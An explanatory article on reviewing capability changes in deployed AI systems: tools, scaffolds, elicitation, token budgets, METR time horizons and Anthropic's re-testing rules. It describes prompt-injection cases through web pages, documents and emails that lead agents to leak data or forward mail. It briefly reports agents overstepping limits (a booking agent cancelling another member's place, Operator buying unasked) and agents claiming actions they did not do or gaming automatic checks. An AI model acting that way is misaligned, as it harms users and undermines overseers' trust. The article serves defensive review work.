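# Reviewing and red-teaming capability changes in deployed AI systems

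## What changes in a deployed AI system, and what a review involves

A deployed AI system consists of an AI model and the instructions, tools, permissions, memory and safeguards around it when people use it. The model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic sets by training. The weights then stay fixed until the developer replaces them, but the rest of the system can change from one day to the next. A company can connect the model to a database, rewrite its instructions or let it spend money, and the system can then do things it could not do before, or could not do reliably. Any change with that effect is a capability change.

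Developers and the companies that build products on their models both review such changes. A review includes testing and red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers or misusers to find failures. Ordinary software is reviewed in similar ways, but a model's behaviour isn't written line by line, so reviewers can't tell from the code in advance what a new connection will make possible.

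### The parts that can change

An AI agent is a model that directs its own steps and tool use. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment it runs in. In its example of an expenses claim, Anthropic's model Claude can read a hotel receipt without tools but needs them to file it. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, distinguishes eight layers and separates approval of the model from approval of the system. The division below differs slightly from both because it picks out the parts that can change while the others stay the same.

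| Part | Example of a change | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A newer version, or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) | The developer, though some developers let customers fine-tune |
| System instructions | A new paragraph on handling complaints | The company building the product |
| Scaffold, the software that plans steps, calls tools and feeds results back | More steps before the system must stop | Whoever builds the product, sometimes the developer |
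| Tools | A browser, a mailbox, a payment service | The company; users can often switch tools on or off |
| Permissions | Write access to files that the system could only read | The company, and often the user |
| Memory | Notes that carry over between conversations | The company sets the rules; use fills the memory |
| Safeguards | A looser filter, or one confirmation step fewer | The developer for refusal training; the company for approvals and limits |
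| Access | A staff tool opens to the public | The developer for the model; the company for the product |

A developer cannot test a model before release with everything that customers will later connect to it, such as a mailbox added a year afterwards. Anthropic trains its models to recognise attacks and monitors live traffic, but customers choose which tools and data an agent gets. Users of Anthropic's own apps can also set each action to run freely, need approval or stay blocked. Many agents load standing instructions from plain text files, and Liu points out that a company can change what its agent does by editing one of these files, without retraining the model. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, allows for such changes by treating one model as having many versions, some of which differ only in their tools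 or safeguards.

### A shop assistant gets a browser, a mailbox and a refund button

A hypothetical furniture shop's website has an assistant built on a developer's model whose weights never change. At first the assistant only answers questions. An honest customer can find out how long the warranty lasts. Someone with bad intentions can coax the assistant into drafting a scam letter, but it produces only text, which a person still has to use. An attacker outside the chat has no obvious way to influence the model, because it reads only the shop's own documents and the customer's messages.

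Then the shop gives the assistant a browser. The customer can now ask whether the courier has reported delays. The misuser can have the assistant collect scattered details about a private person. The outsider gains the most, because the model will now read pages that outsiders write. That makes prompt injection possible, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes as a third party (neither the user nor the AI) inserting malicious instructions into the conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that the instructions can sit in a web page as text that people would not notice. After OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser, security researchers manipulated its agent with a few words in a Google Doc, and the company wrote that agent mode "expands the security threat surface". For the furniture shop, a doctored page could steer customers to a fake payment site. It could also get the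 assistant to open a web address containing the customer's details, which would send them to the owner of the address.

The next addition, a mailbox, lets customers settle delivery problems by email, but it also lets a misuser try to obtain other people's correspondence. An outsider can now reach the assistant by sending an email instead of waiting for it to visit a page. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a community that publishes security advice, describes a nearly identical case in which an assistant only needs to read mail, but the plugin its builder chose can also send it. A malicious message tricks the model into searching the inbox and forwarding what it finds. One real attack of this type posed as a colleague's follow-up about restructuring papers. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it worked in half of the trials when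 the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

An agent that can issue refunds gets an honest customer their money back within a minute. But a dishonest customer can claim that a parcel never arrived, and an outsider can try to get a refund on someone else's order. OpenAI compares such an agent to a human customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker, so it has a separate system cap the amounts.

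The refund button would have been a smaller risk on the original assistant. OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the browser is a source, the refund button is a sink, and the mailbox is both. A reviewer who looks at each tool alone can find them all acceptable and miss an attack that enters through one and acts through another. This is a good reason to assess what the whole system can do, the approach taken in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents. Apollo Research, a group that studies AI risks, recommends auditing any proposal to change an AI system's "affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world.

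OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for the risk that arises when an AI system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. It ranked sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks and third in the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) checked against thousands of real incidents.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A system's capabilities are distinct from its propensities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because the definition does not depend on the system wanting anything. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as making up sources or pressing on past an obstacle. A safeguard is anything that limits harm, such as refusal training, a filter, a spending cap, or a requirement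 for human approval.

A case from Australia shows all of these at once. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), a law firm's account of its testing work, describes a gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to cancel other members' places on the waiting list and, without being asked, cancelled one, which moved its own user up a position. It had the capability to cancel and a propensity to use whatever worked, and the booking system had no safeguard to stop one member's software from removing another member. Fixing any one of these would have prevented the cancellation, but the fixes require very different work from different people.

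Training can act as a safeguard by changing a model's propensities, but it guarantees little. OpenAI trained its Operator agent to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases, yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recounts an incident in which Operator bought something for a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option. A cap inside the payment system would have applied regardless of what the model did. ZwillGen makes the same distinction for written rules, saying that an instruction an agent can reinterpret or modify is not an enforceable boundary.

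When a system's capabilities change, reviewers need to ask what it can newly do and whether the old safeguards still work. The second question is easy to miss. Suppose the furniture shop has a filter that checks chat replies for personal data. The filter was adequate when the system could send only chat replies, but it doesn't check outgoing emails. Adding tools can also weaken human approval, even if the approval step itself hasn't changed, because Anthropic found that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests when a task needs dozens of actions. An agent may also split a consequential action into steps that each look harmless to the person approving them.

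### The steps of a review

Suppose the shop is about to switch on refunds. The review begins with a description of the change and the whole system that will result. ZwillGen's testers first set the test accounts, the forbidden actions and the conditions for stopping, then map the agent's tools, permissions, stored state and connections. They report that this mapping often reveals that the system can do more than its product team intended. One cause is that a plugin a team tried out and dropped may still be available to the model, as OWASP warns.

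The next step is threat modelling, which means working out who might do harm, how they might do it, and how serious the harm could be. For the shop, the threats are fraud and leaked customer records. The developer of a leading model also has to consider whether it could help someone build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The choice of tests depends on which of these threats is being assessed. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three levels of effort. The lowest compares the new model's scores with those of a model already judged safe. The middle level tests for a specific skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think a novice would need to acquire to cause serious harm. The highest simulates a large part of the threat scenario, with some novices using the model and others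 working without it.

The tests mean little without elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a system can do. A low score may mean that the system is incapable, or only that the testers gave it a poor prompt and too little time. The EU Code therefore requires its signatories to use elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists computing time, scaffold, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as things testers can adjust. Tools and scaffolds alone can change results substantially.

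Red teamers then attack the assembled system, and somebody decides whether to release the change. The Frontier Model Forum advises separating the people who assess from the people who build. The shop could also approve the change with limits, such as capping refunds at a small sum or having a member of staff approve each one. For the most severe risks, large developers publish safety frameworks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds in advance at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and nine stated conditions for halting a deployment.

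Release can start with a few users, and monitoring follows. According to OWASP, logs and rate limits do not prevent excessive agency, but they reduce the damage and give people time to notice it. Findings from monitoring go back to the start of the process. In a course on coding agents, Anthropic tells teams to rerun their tests whenever someone edits the agent's instruction files, and to write a new test after every incident. In practice the steps overlap, and teams often return to the threat model after a bad red-team result.

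### Fixed tests and live attackers

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do in some domain. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches one for a refund agent, in which a second model plays a frustrated customer. To pass, the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. The grader checks the records as well as the conversation, because an agent can claim to have done something it hasn't.

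Because a model's output varies, testers run each task many times and have to decide which measure of success matters. Customers need an agent to succeed consistently, and one that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. An attacker needs only one success. If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each independent try, it has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

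A fixed test is useful because anyone can repeat it. Once an agent passes nearly every time, the same tasks become a regression test, which shows whether a later change has broken something that used to work. But the test covers only what its author thought of. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

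Red teamers look for failures that fixed tests miss. ZwillGen's testers give an agent a goal but no route to it, block the obvious way, and watch whether it asks for help, stops, or treats the block as a technical problem to solve. This finds failures that no list would have contained. But it is slow, its results depend on who is attacking, and a week without a successful attack is only weak evidence about the next. Red teaming and fixed tests work best in sequence, with each successful attack written up as a fixed test for the next version.

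### Testing with the safeguards off

A model that refuses every dangerous request may lack the capability to help, or its safeguards may be blocking that capability. To find out which, developers test a version without refusal training or filters, sometimes called a "helpful-only" model, alongside the version the public will use. Tests of the helpful-only model give an estimate of the harm that could follow if someone got around the safeguards or stole the weights, while tests of the public version show how well the safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either result alone can mislead, and they explain what each combination of results implies.

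| | Safeguards on: refuses reliably | Safeguards on: often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards off: no dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Safeguards off: dangerous capability found** | Controlled access may be acceptable; the weights need protection | No release before stronger safeguards |

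The furniture shop cannot obtain a helpful-only model from its developer, but it can run a similar test by switching off its own controls. In a copy of the system with fake money, it turns off the refund cap and the approval step and sends in hostile emails. If no refund goes out, the model is resisting the attacks. If refunds go out and stop only when the cap and the approval step are restored, the shop's money depends entirely on those two controls.

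Bowen and colleagues stress that both kinds of test give only a lower bound on the risk. Better elicitation might bring out a capability testers missed, and attackers keep finding new ways past refusals. A new tool can also move a system from the top row of the table to the bottom row without any change to its weights, and the developer then has to run both tests again.

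## How capabilities grow without training a new model

By 2023, researchers had published many ways to improve a model after its main training had ended. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected results for these post-training enhancements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They sorted the enhancements into five types and estimated how much each enhancement helped, without running experiments of their own.

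Tool use means teaching a model to work with outside software. Toolformer fine-tuned a small model to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, that text includes a few worked solutions, and the model then writes out its own reasoning before it answers. Scaffolding often runs the model many times and passes information between the runs. The LATS agent has the model propose several next steps, try them (for instance by running the code it wrote), score the results and continue from the most promising one.

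The other two types start from a model's own output. In solution choice, a model writes many answers and something selects one. In verification, for example, the model writes 100 solutions to a maths problem, and a copy of the model fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions submits the one it rates highest. Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning. In one experiment, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the model trained on those that worked.

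### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with an improvement in recalling facts, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores p on a test, and an enhancement raises its score to p\*. If a model without the enhancement would need a larger amount of training computation, C′, to score p\*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C.

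In a hypothetical example, a developer trains three versions of a model with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, and they score 40%, 50% and 60% on a test of factual questions. Each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 percentage points. The developer then gives the smallest version a browser, and its score rises to 47%. Without the browser, reaching that score would take 10^0.7, or about 5, units of computation, so the browser's compute-equivalent gain is about 5.

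If a tenfold increase in training compute adds only 2 points on another test, the same 7-point improvement gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10^3.5, or about 3,200. The browser helps no more than before, and the gain is larger only because extra training raises scores on that test so little. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers. They estimated that fine-tuning combined with a vote among many answers had a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark, and they thought some of their estimates for Minerva were implausibly high.

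They rarely had a full curve to read from, so they looked for a small model that, with the enhancement, beat a larger one. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3 on factual knowledge, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20-fold. The table gives their estimates for the five examples above, along with the one-time computation each enhancement required, as a share of that used in the original training.

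| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS agent | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Solution choice | Verification | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
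| Data | Training on self-written puzzles | Over 22 on programming puzzles | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

These costs matter for oversight. The computation used to train GPT-4 cost roughly $50 million, which few organisations could afford, whereas fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A 200-fold increase in the cost of each answer would ruin a company that serves millions of people, but a misuser who needs only one good answer could easily afford it.

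### What the measure leaves out

A compute-equivalent gain describes the effect of one enhancement on one task, whereas more training usually improves a model much more broadly than giving it a calculator does. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation even though it could use a translation tool. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well, which biases the estimates upward.

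The gains from different enhancements may not simply add together. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when a developer uses several enhancements for the same task, but they found few studies that tested enhancements both separately and together. There is some evidence from AlphaCode, a programming system whose developers added six enhancements to a model one after another. The share of problems the model solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, although three of the six steps lowered the score slightly.

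An enhancement may also help one model more than another. Chain-of-thought prompting helped large models more than small ones, and the small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. However, the estimate for chain-of-thought prompting came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. Proper training would have raised its score, so the comparison overstated the benefit of the prompting. Davidson and colleagues got a much lower estimate when they repeated the comparison with newer models.

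The measure is undefined when a model cannot attempt the task without the enhancement. One group of chemists connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot, and the resulting agent synthesised several substances. No amount of extra training would let a model do that without the robot. Many changes to deployed systems are of this type, including the furniture shop's refund button, and a reviewer cannot express them as an equivalent amount of additional computation.

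### The same model in different scaffolds

A score on an agent benchmark depends on both the model and the scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) separates their effects using public entries on SWE-bench, a set of 500 real programming problems. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 problems, a range of nearly 30 points.

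Different teams submitted these entries at different times, so more than the scaffold varied. When a team resubmitted the same scaffold with the same model, the results still differed by a median of 5.4 points. The differences between scaffolds were nearly three times as large. But some of the scaffolds were poor, and a competent team improving a good one would gain less. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study with a similar spread, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high.

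Controlled comparisons tend to be small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models in four scaffolds on 15 simulated retail tasks, with one attempt at each. Changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks. A scaffold that provided worked examples was the joint best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but the second worst for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Fifteen tasks are too few to rank scaffolds, but the result fits the older finding that a gain on one model may not carry over to another.

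Developers may have an advantage in getting the most from their own models. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own agent software than in the benchmark's general-purpose scaffold, though on only ten scenarios. Two open models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, gained 10.6% and 8.6% from the same software. Developers may train their models with particular software in mind. If so, an outside tester with a generic scaffold will measure less capability than customers get on the first day.

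Scaffolds also affect which tasks a model solves. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds with the same model. Together, the scaffolds solved 184 programming issues. The best one solved 147, and only 52 were solved by every scaffold. So the model could solve 37 issues that its best scaffold missed, although some of these may be luck, because five scaffolds give the model five chances. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows how such differences arise. Claude Opus 4.5 fell back on reading information from images at a rate of 3% in one scaffold and 62% in another, and the second scaffold was less accurate largely because these fallbacks failed.

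How much the scaffold matters varies greatly by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, where 1 means identical rankings. The figure was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.15 on a benchmark of web tasks, though the second figure had wide uncertainty. A scaffold usually comes with its own tools, so most of these comparisons change the tools along with the planning software and can't show how much the tools contribute by themselves.

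### More computation for each answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token requires computation. Testers normally cap the tokens a model may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has studied the effect of raising this cap. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. The models could submit many answers, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

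| Benchmark | Usual cap in tokens | Raised cap | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
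| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains are small for different reasons. Testers already use large token caps for the two programming benchmarks, and most of the improvement comes below those caps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when the cap rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

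McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, which is generous, because a real user has to know which answer to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points without it. A programmer can often get such feedback by running the code, but someone asking for medical advice usually can't.

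The largest effects appeared in cybersecurity. AISI found in March 2026 that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further progress on the hardest tasks takes more and more tokens. Around 8% of the tasks in its set required at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

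AISI also estimates the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the best models, that length was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. AISI had previously found that the length at the smaller cap doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. A sevenfold increase is almost three doublings, so raising the cap increased the length by as much as about 13 months of new releases would at that rate.

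AISI reports that without the low cap, models succeed so often on its narrow tasks that it can't calculate a task length, which is why the cap is used. The cap keeps models comparable, but results under it understate what they can do with more tokens and a better scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's 2025 update for the broader point that results on hard tasks increasingly depend on how much computation a test allows.

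### The overall pace

METR publishes the best-known measure of how quickly AI agents are improving, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

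When METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time before the update at four months. The update added tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

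This trend reflects both new models and better ways of using them. Before each evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes errors unrelated to ability. It also checks that the model had enough tokens. Newer and older models on the chart therefore differ in their weights, scaffolds and often token budgets. The chart shows how fast the best available agents improve, but not how much last year's model would gain from this year's scaffold. The rate of improvement also depends on the test conditions. AISI found that the recent trend in its own cyber tasks was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

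The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

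It is also unclear how much of this pace carries over to work that a computer cannot check. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

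### Is a test at release a lower bound?

Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should treat the dangerous capabilities they measure in a model as a lower bound on what is possible. Anyone who holds the same weights next year can use the testers' set-up and may also have better tools and scaffolds. OpenAI has also described elicitation results as a lower bound. Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, meaning that developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level that would cause concern. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a threshold as met once the model passed half of the tasks. Testing rules written from 2023 onwards included their own allowances for later gains.

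The argument holds for the best result anyone can get from a fixed set of weights, but not for every system that uses them. A company that changes its scaffold can lose abilities that the old one brought out. In the retail test described above, one widely used scaffold gave the worst results for all three models. The bound also doesn't apply to a successor with new weights. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, even though they were better on average.

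A score can also be too high to serve as a lower bound on useful ability. METR has people look for runs in which an agent got credit without doing the task. It has also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check. Test material can leak into the set-up. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mentions a report that one benchmark's official scaffold contained examples that overlapped with the benchmark's test questions. Even when a team's methods are honest, luck can raise the score on a small test. A reviewer should therefore ask how reliable a result is before treating it as a lower bound.

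Even with a reliable minimum, a reviewer doesn't know how much more capability there is to find. There may not be much if the developer tested thoroughly. Nearly doubling an already large token budget on SWE-Bench Pro raised the score by 0.3 points, and some enhancements, such as taking a vote among many answers, seem to offer only a one-time gain. Newer models also benefit less from some outside help. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the average score on all five benchmarks, but the benefit tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. With only six models the pattern is rough, but it suggests that models can increasingly do on their own what used to require a scaffold.

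Newer models gain more from long attempts than older ones do. A developer could test last year's methods thoroughly, find little left to gain from them, and still miss what the model can do with 50 million tokens. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores at different token budgets. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the model can probably do more. If it is flat in several good scaffolds, there is less reason to expect surprising gains from the same tools.

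Prices and tools will still change after release. As tokens become cheaper, more people will be able to afford the long runs that only well-funded testers can pay for today. A thorough test of the furniture shop's original assistant could have shown how well it wrote a scam letter, but not whether an outsider could make it issue a refund, because it had no tool for issuing one.

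## Re-testing by compute and calendar, 2023 to 2025

Later enhancements can make a developer's test results out of date, so the developer needs a rule for when to test again. Anthropic published the first such rule in September 2023, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish a policy of this kind. The policy covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It had two triggers for review, one based on training compute and the other on the calendar.

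### Anthropic's rule of 2023

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which meant early signs of dangerous abilities but no significant risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs that it could replicate itself. Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to monitor "fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements".

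Effective compute was roughly the amount of computation that a developer would have needed to train the model without any improvements in technique. If a developer doubles its training computation and also finds a method that makes each unit of computation twice as productive, effective compute rises fourfold. One of Anthropic's methods was to estimate it from how well a model predicted text in a test set, since this improves fairly predictably with more training. Effective compute is similar to compute-equivalent gain, but it describes the training of a whole model instead of the effect of one enhancement on one task.

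A model can become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic designed its tests to give an early warning, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next. The remaining factor of 1.5 in the buffer allowed training to continue during testing.

The policy's definition of danger also allowed for later enhancements. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could reach that level with fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds or prompts that cost less than 1% of what its training cost. The five enhancements priced in the previous section each had a one-time cost of about 0.1% of training cost or less.

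Two other provisions applied to models already in use. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated a deployed model that could pass the ASL-3 tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Red teamers also had to attack every form in which Anthropic offered an ASL-3 model, including any service that let customers fine-tune it. A new form of access could therefore require new red teaming, but only for models more dangerous than Claude 2.

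### Why Anthropic counted in months

Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval made its teams prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold buffer because, Anthropic explained, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), kept the fourfold rule and the six-month interval.

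The six months were a proxy for accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation, including better prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no more precise metric for the effect of these improvements. The estimates of compute-equivalent gain show why this effect is hard to measure, since the same enhancement can help a great deal on one test and not at all on another. A date is crude, but anyone can check it, and it doesn't depend on a contested measurement.

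In defining one of its capability thresholds, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and post-training enhancements a factor of 3, which Anthropic described as an informal estimate. Multiplied together, the three factors give a rough overall pace of 35-fold a year.

Computation and algorithms alone grew about 12-fold a year, or about fourfold every seven months, so the six-month trigger would usually come before the fourfold one. Enhancements growing threefold a year would add a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. A model just short of both triggers would then have advanced about 5.3-fold under the 2023 rule, within the sixfold buffer, but about 6.9-fold under the 2025 rule, which exceeds it. The policy does not include this calculation, and an average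 is a poor guide to any one capability. But the result suggests that the longer interval made the quality of each assessment more important.

### How an assessment worked in version 2.2

An assessment began with a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold or if six months of fine-tuning and elicitation progress had accumulated. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on risk-relevant tasks, such as coding and science. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could order comprehensive testing in other cases too. Otherwise the model needed no more tests. The check covered existing models as well as new ones, so a model could come up for review long after its training had ended.

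In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

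The assessment had four parts:

- **Threat mapping.** Anthropic identified who might do harm, by what route, and which skills the model would need. It also had to argue convincingly that it had not left out any threat that carried substantial risk.
- **Evaluations.** Testers looked for strong evidence that the model lacked those skills. They had to explain the results and check that a low score came from the model's limits and not from a badly designed test.
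- **Elicitation.** Testers used versions without safety training. At a minimum, they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also considered what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolds, more fine-tuning and expert prompts.
- **Forecasting.** Staff estimated informally how much common elicitation methods would improve before the next round, and how the model would then perform on the same tasks.

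Anthropic aimed to finish the testing and make a decision within about a month of the trigger. The team set out the evidence in a Capability Report and argued there that the model was far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the argument succeeded. Before deploying the model, they had to share the report and their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body.

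If the argument failed, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even if no test showed that it had. It would then apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check whether the model also needed the next level. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep the weaker safeguards. Anthropic expected that there might be long periods when it could not show that a model was near a threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

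### The margin for later enhancements

Without a fixed buffer, the margin for later progress depended on what "widely accessible" meant. Anthropic applied the term to techniques available to a group with moderate resources but no confidential information or large amount of custom infrastructure. The model had to stay below the threshold even if such techniques improved at an unsurprising rate.

Anthropic considered that a customer might modify the model through one of the company's fine-tuning products, or that a thief might steal the weights and improve them in the months after the test. The forecast was supposed to show how much margin to leave for each, though Anthropic conceded that "estimating these future effects is very difficult". If a model tested just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than the usual fourfold increase in further training.

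This margin was more flexible than the sixfold buffer and harder for an outsider to check. Two careful teams could look at the same test results and disagree about how much improvement would count as surprising. The judgement also had to remain valid for up to six months, during which developers might release several new scaffolds and tools.

### Three releases and a new browser

Suppose a developer follows version 2.2 and has just finished a comprehensive assessment. It releases a new model every two months, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before.

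| Month | Effective compute, relative to the last comprehensively tested model | Is a new comprehensive assessment due? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Just completed |
| 2 | 1.5 | No |
| 4 | 2.25 | No |
| 6 | About 3.4 | Yes, because six months have passed |

The developer compares each model with the last one that was fully assessed, not with the previous release, so small increases add up. Even so, the calendar rule applies first in the example. For the fourfold rule to apply by month six, each release would need about 1.6 times the effective compute of its predecessor. The example's 1.5-fold growth every two months is about 11-fold growth a year, which is close to the average pace in Anthropic's estimate.

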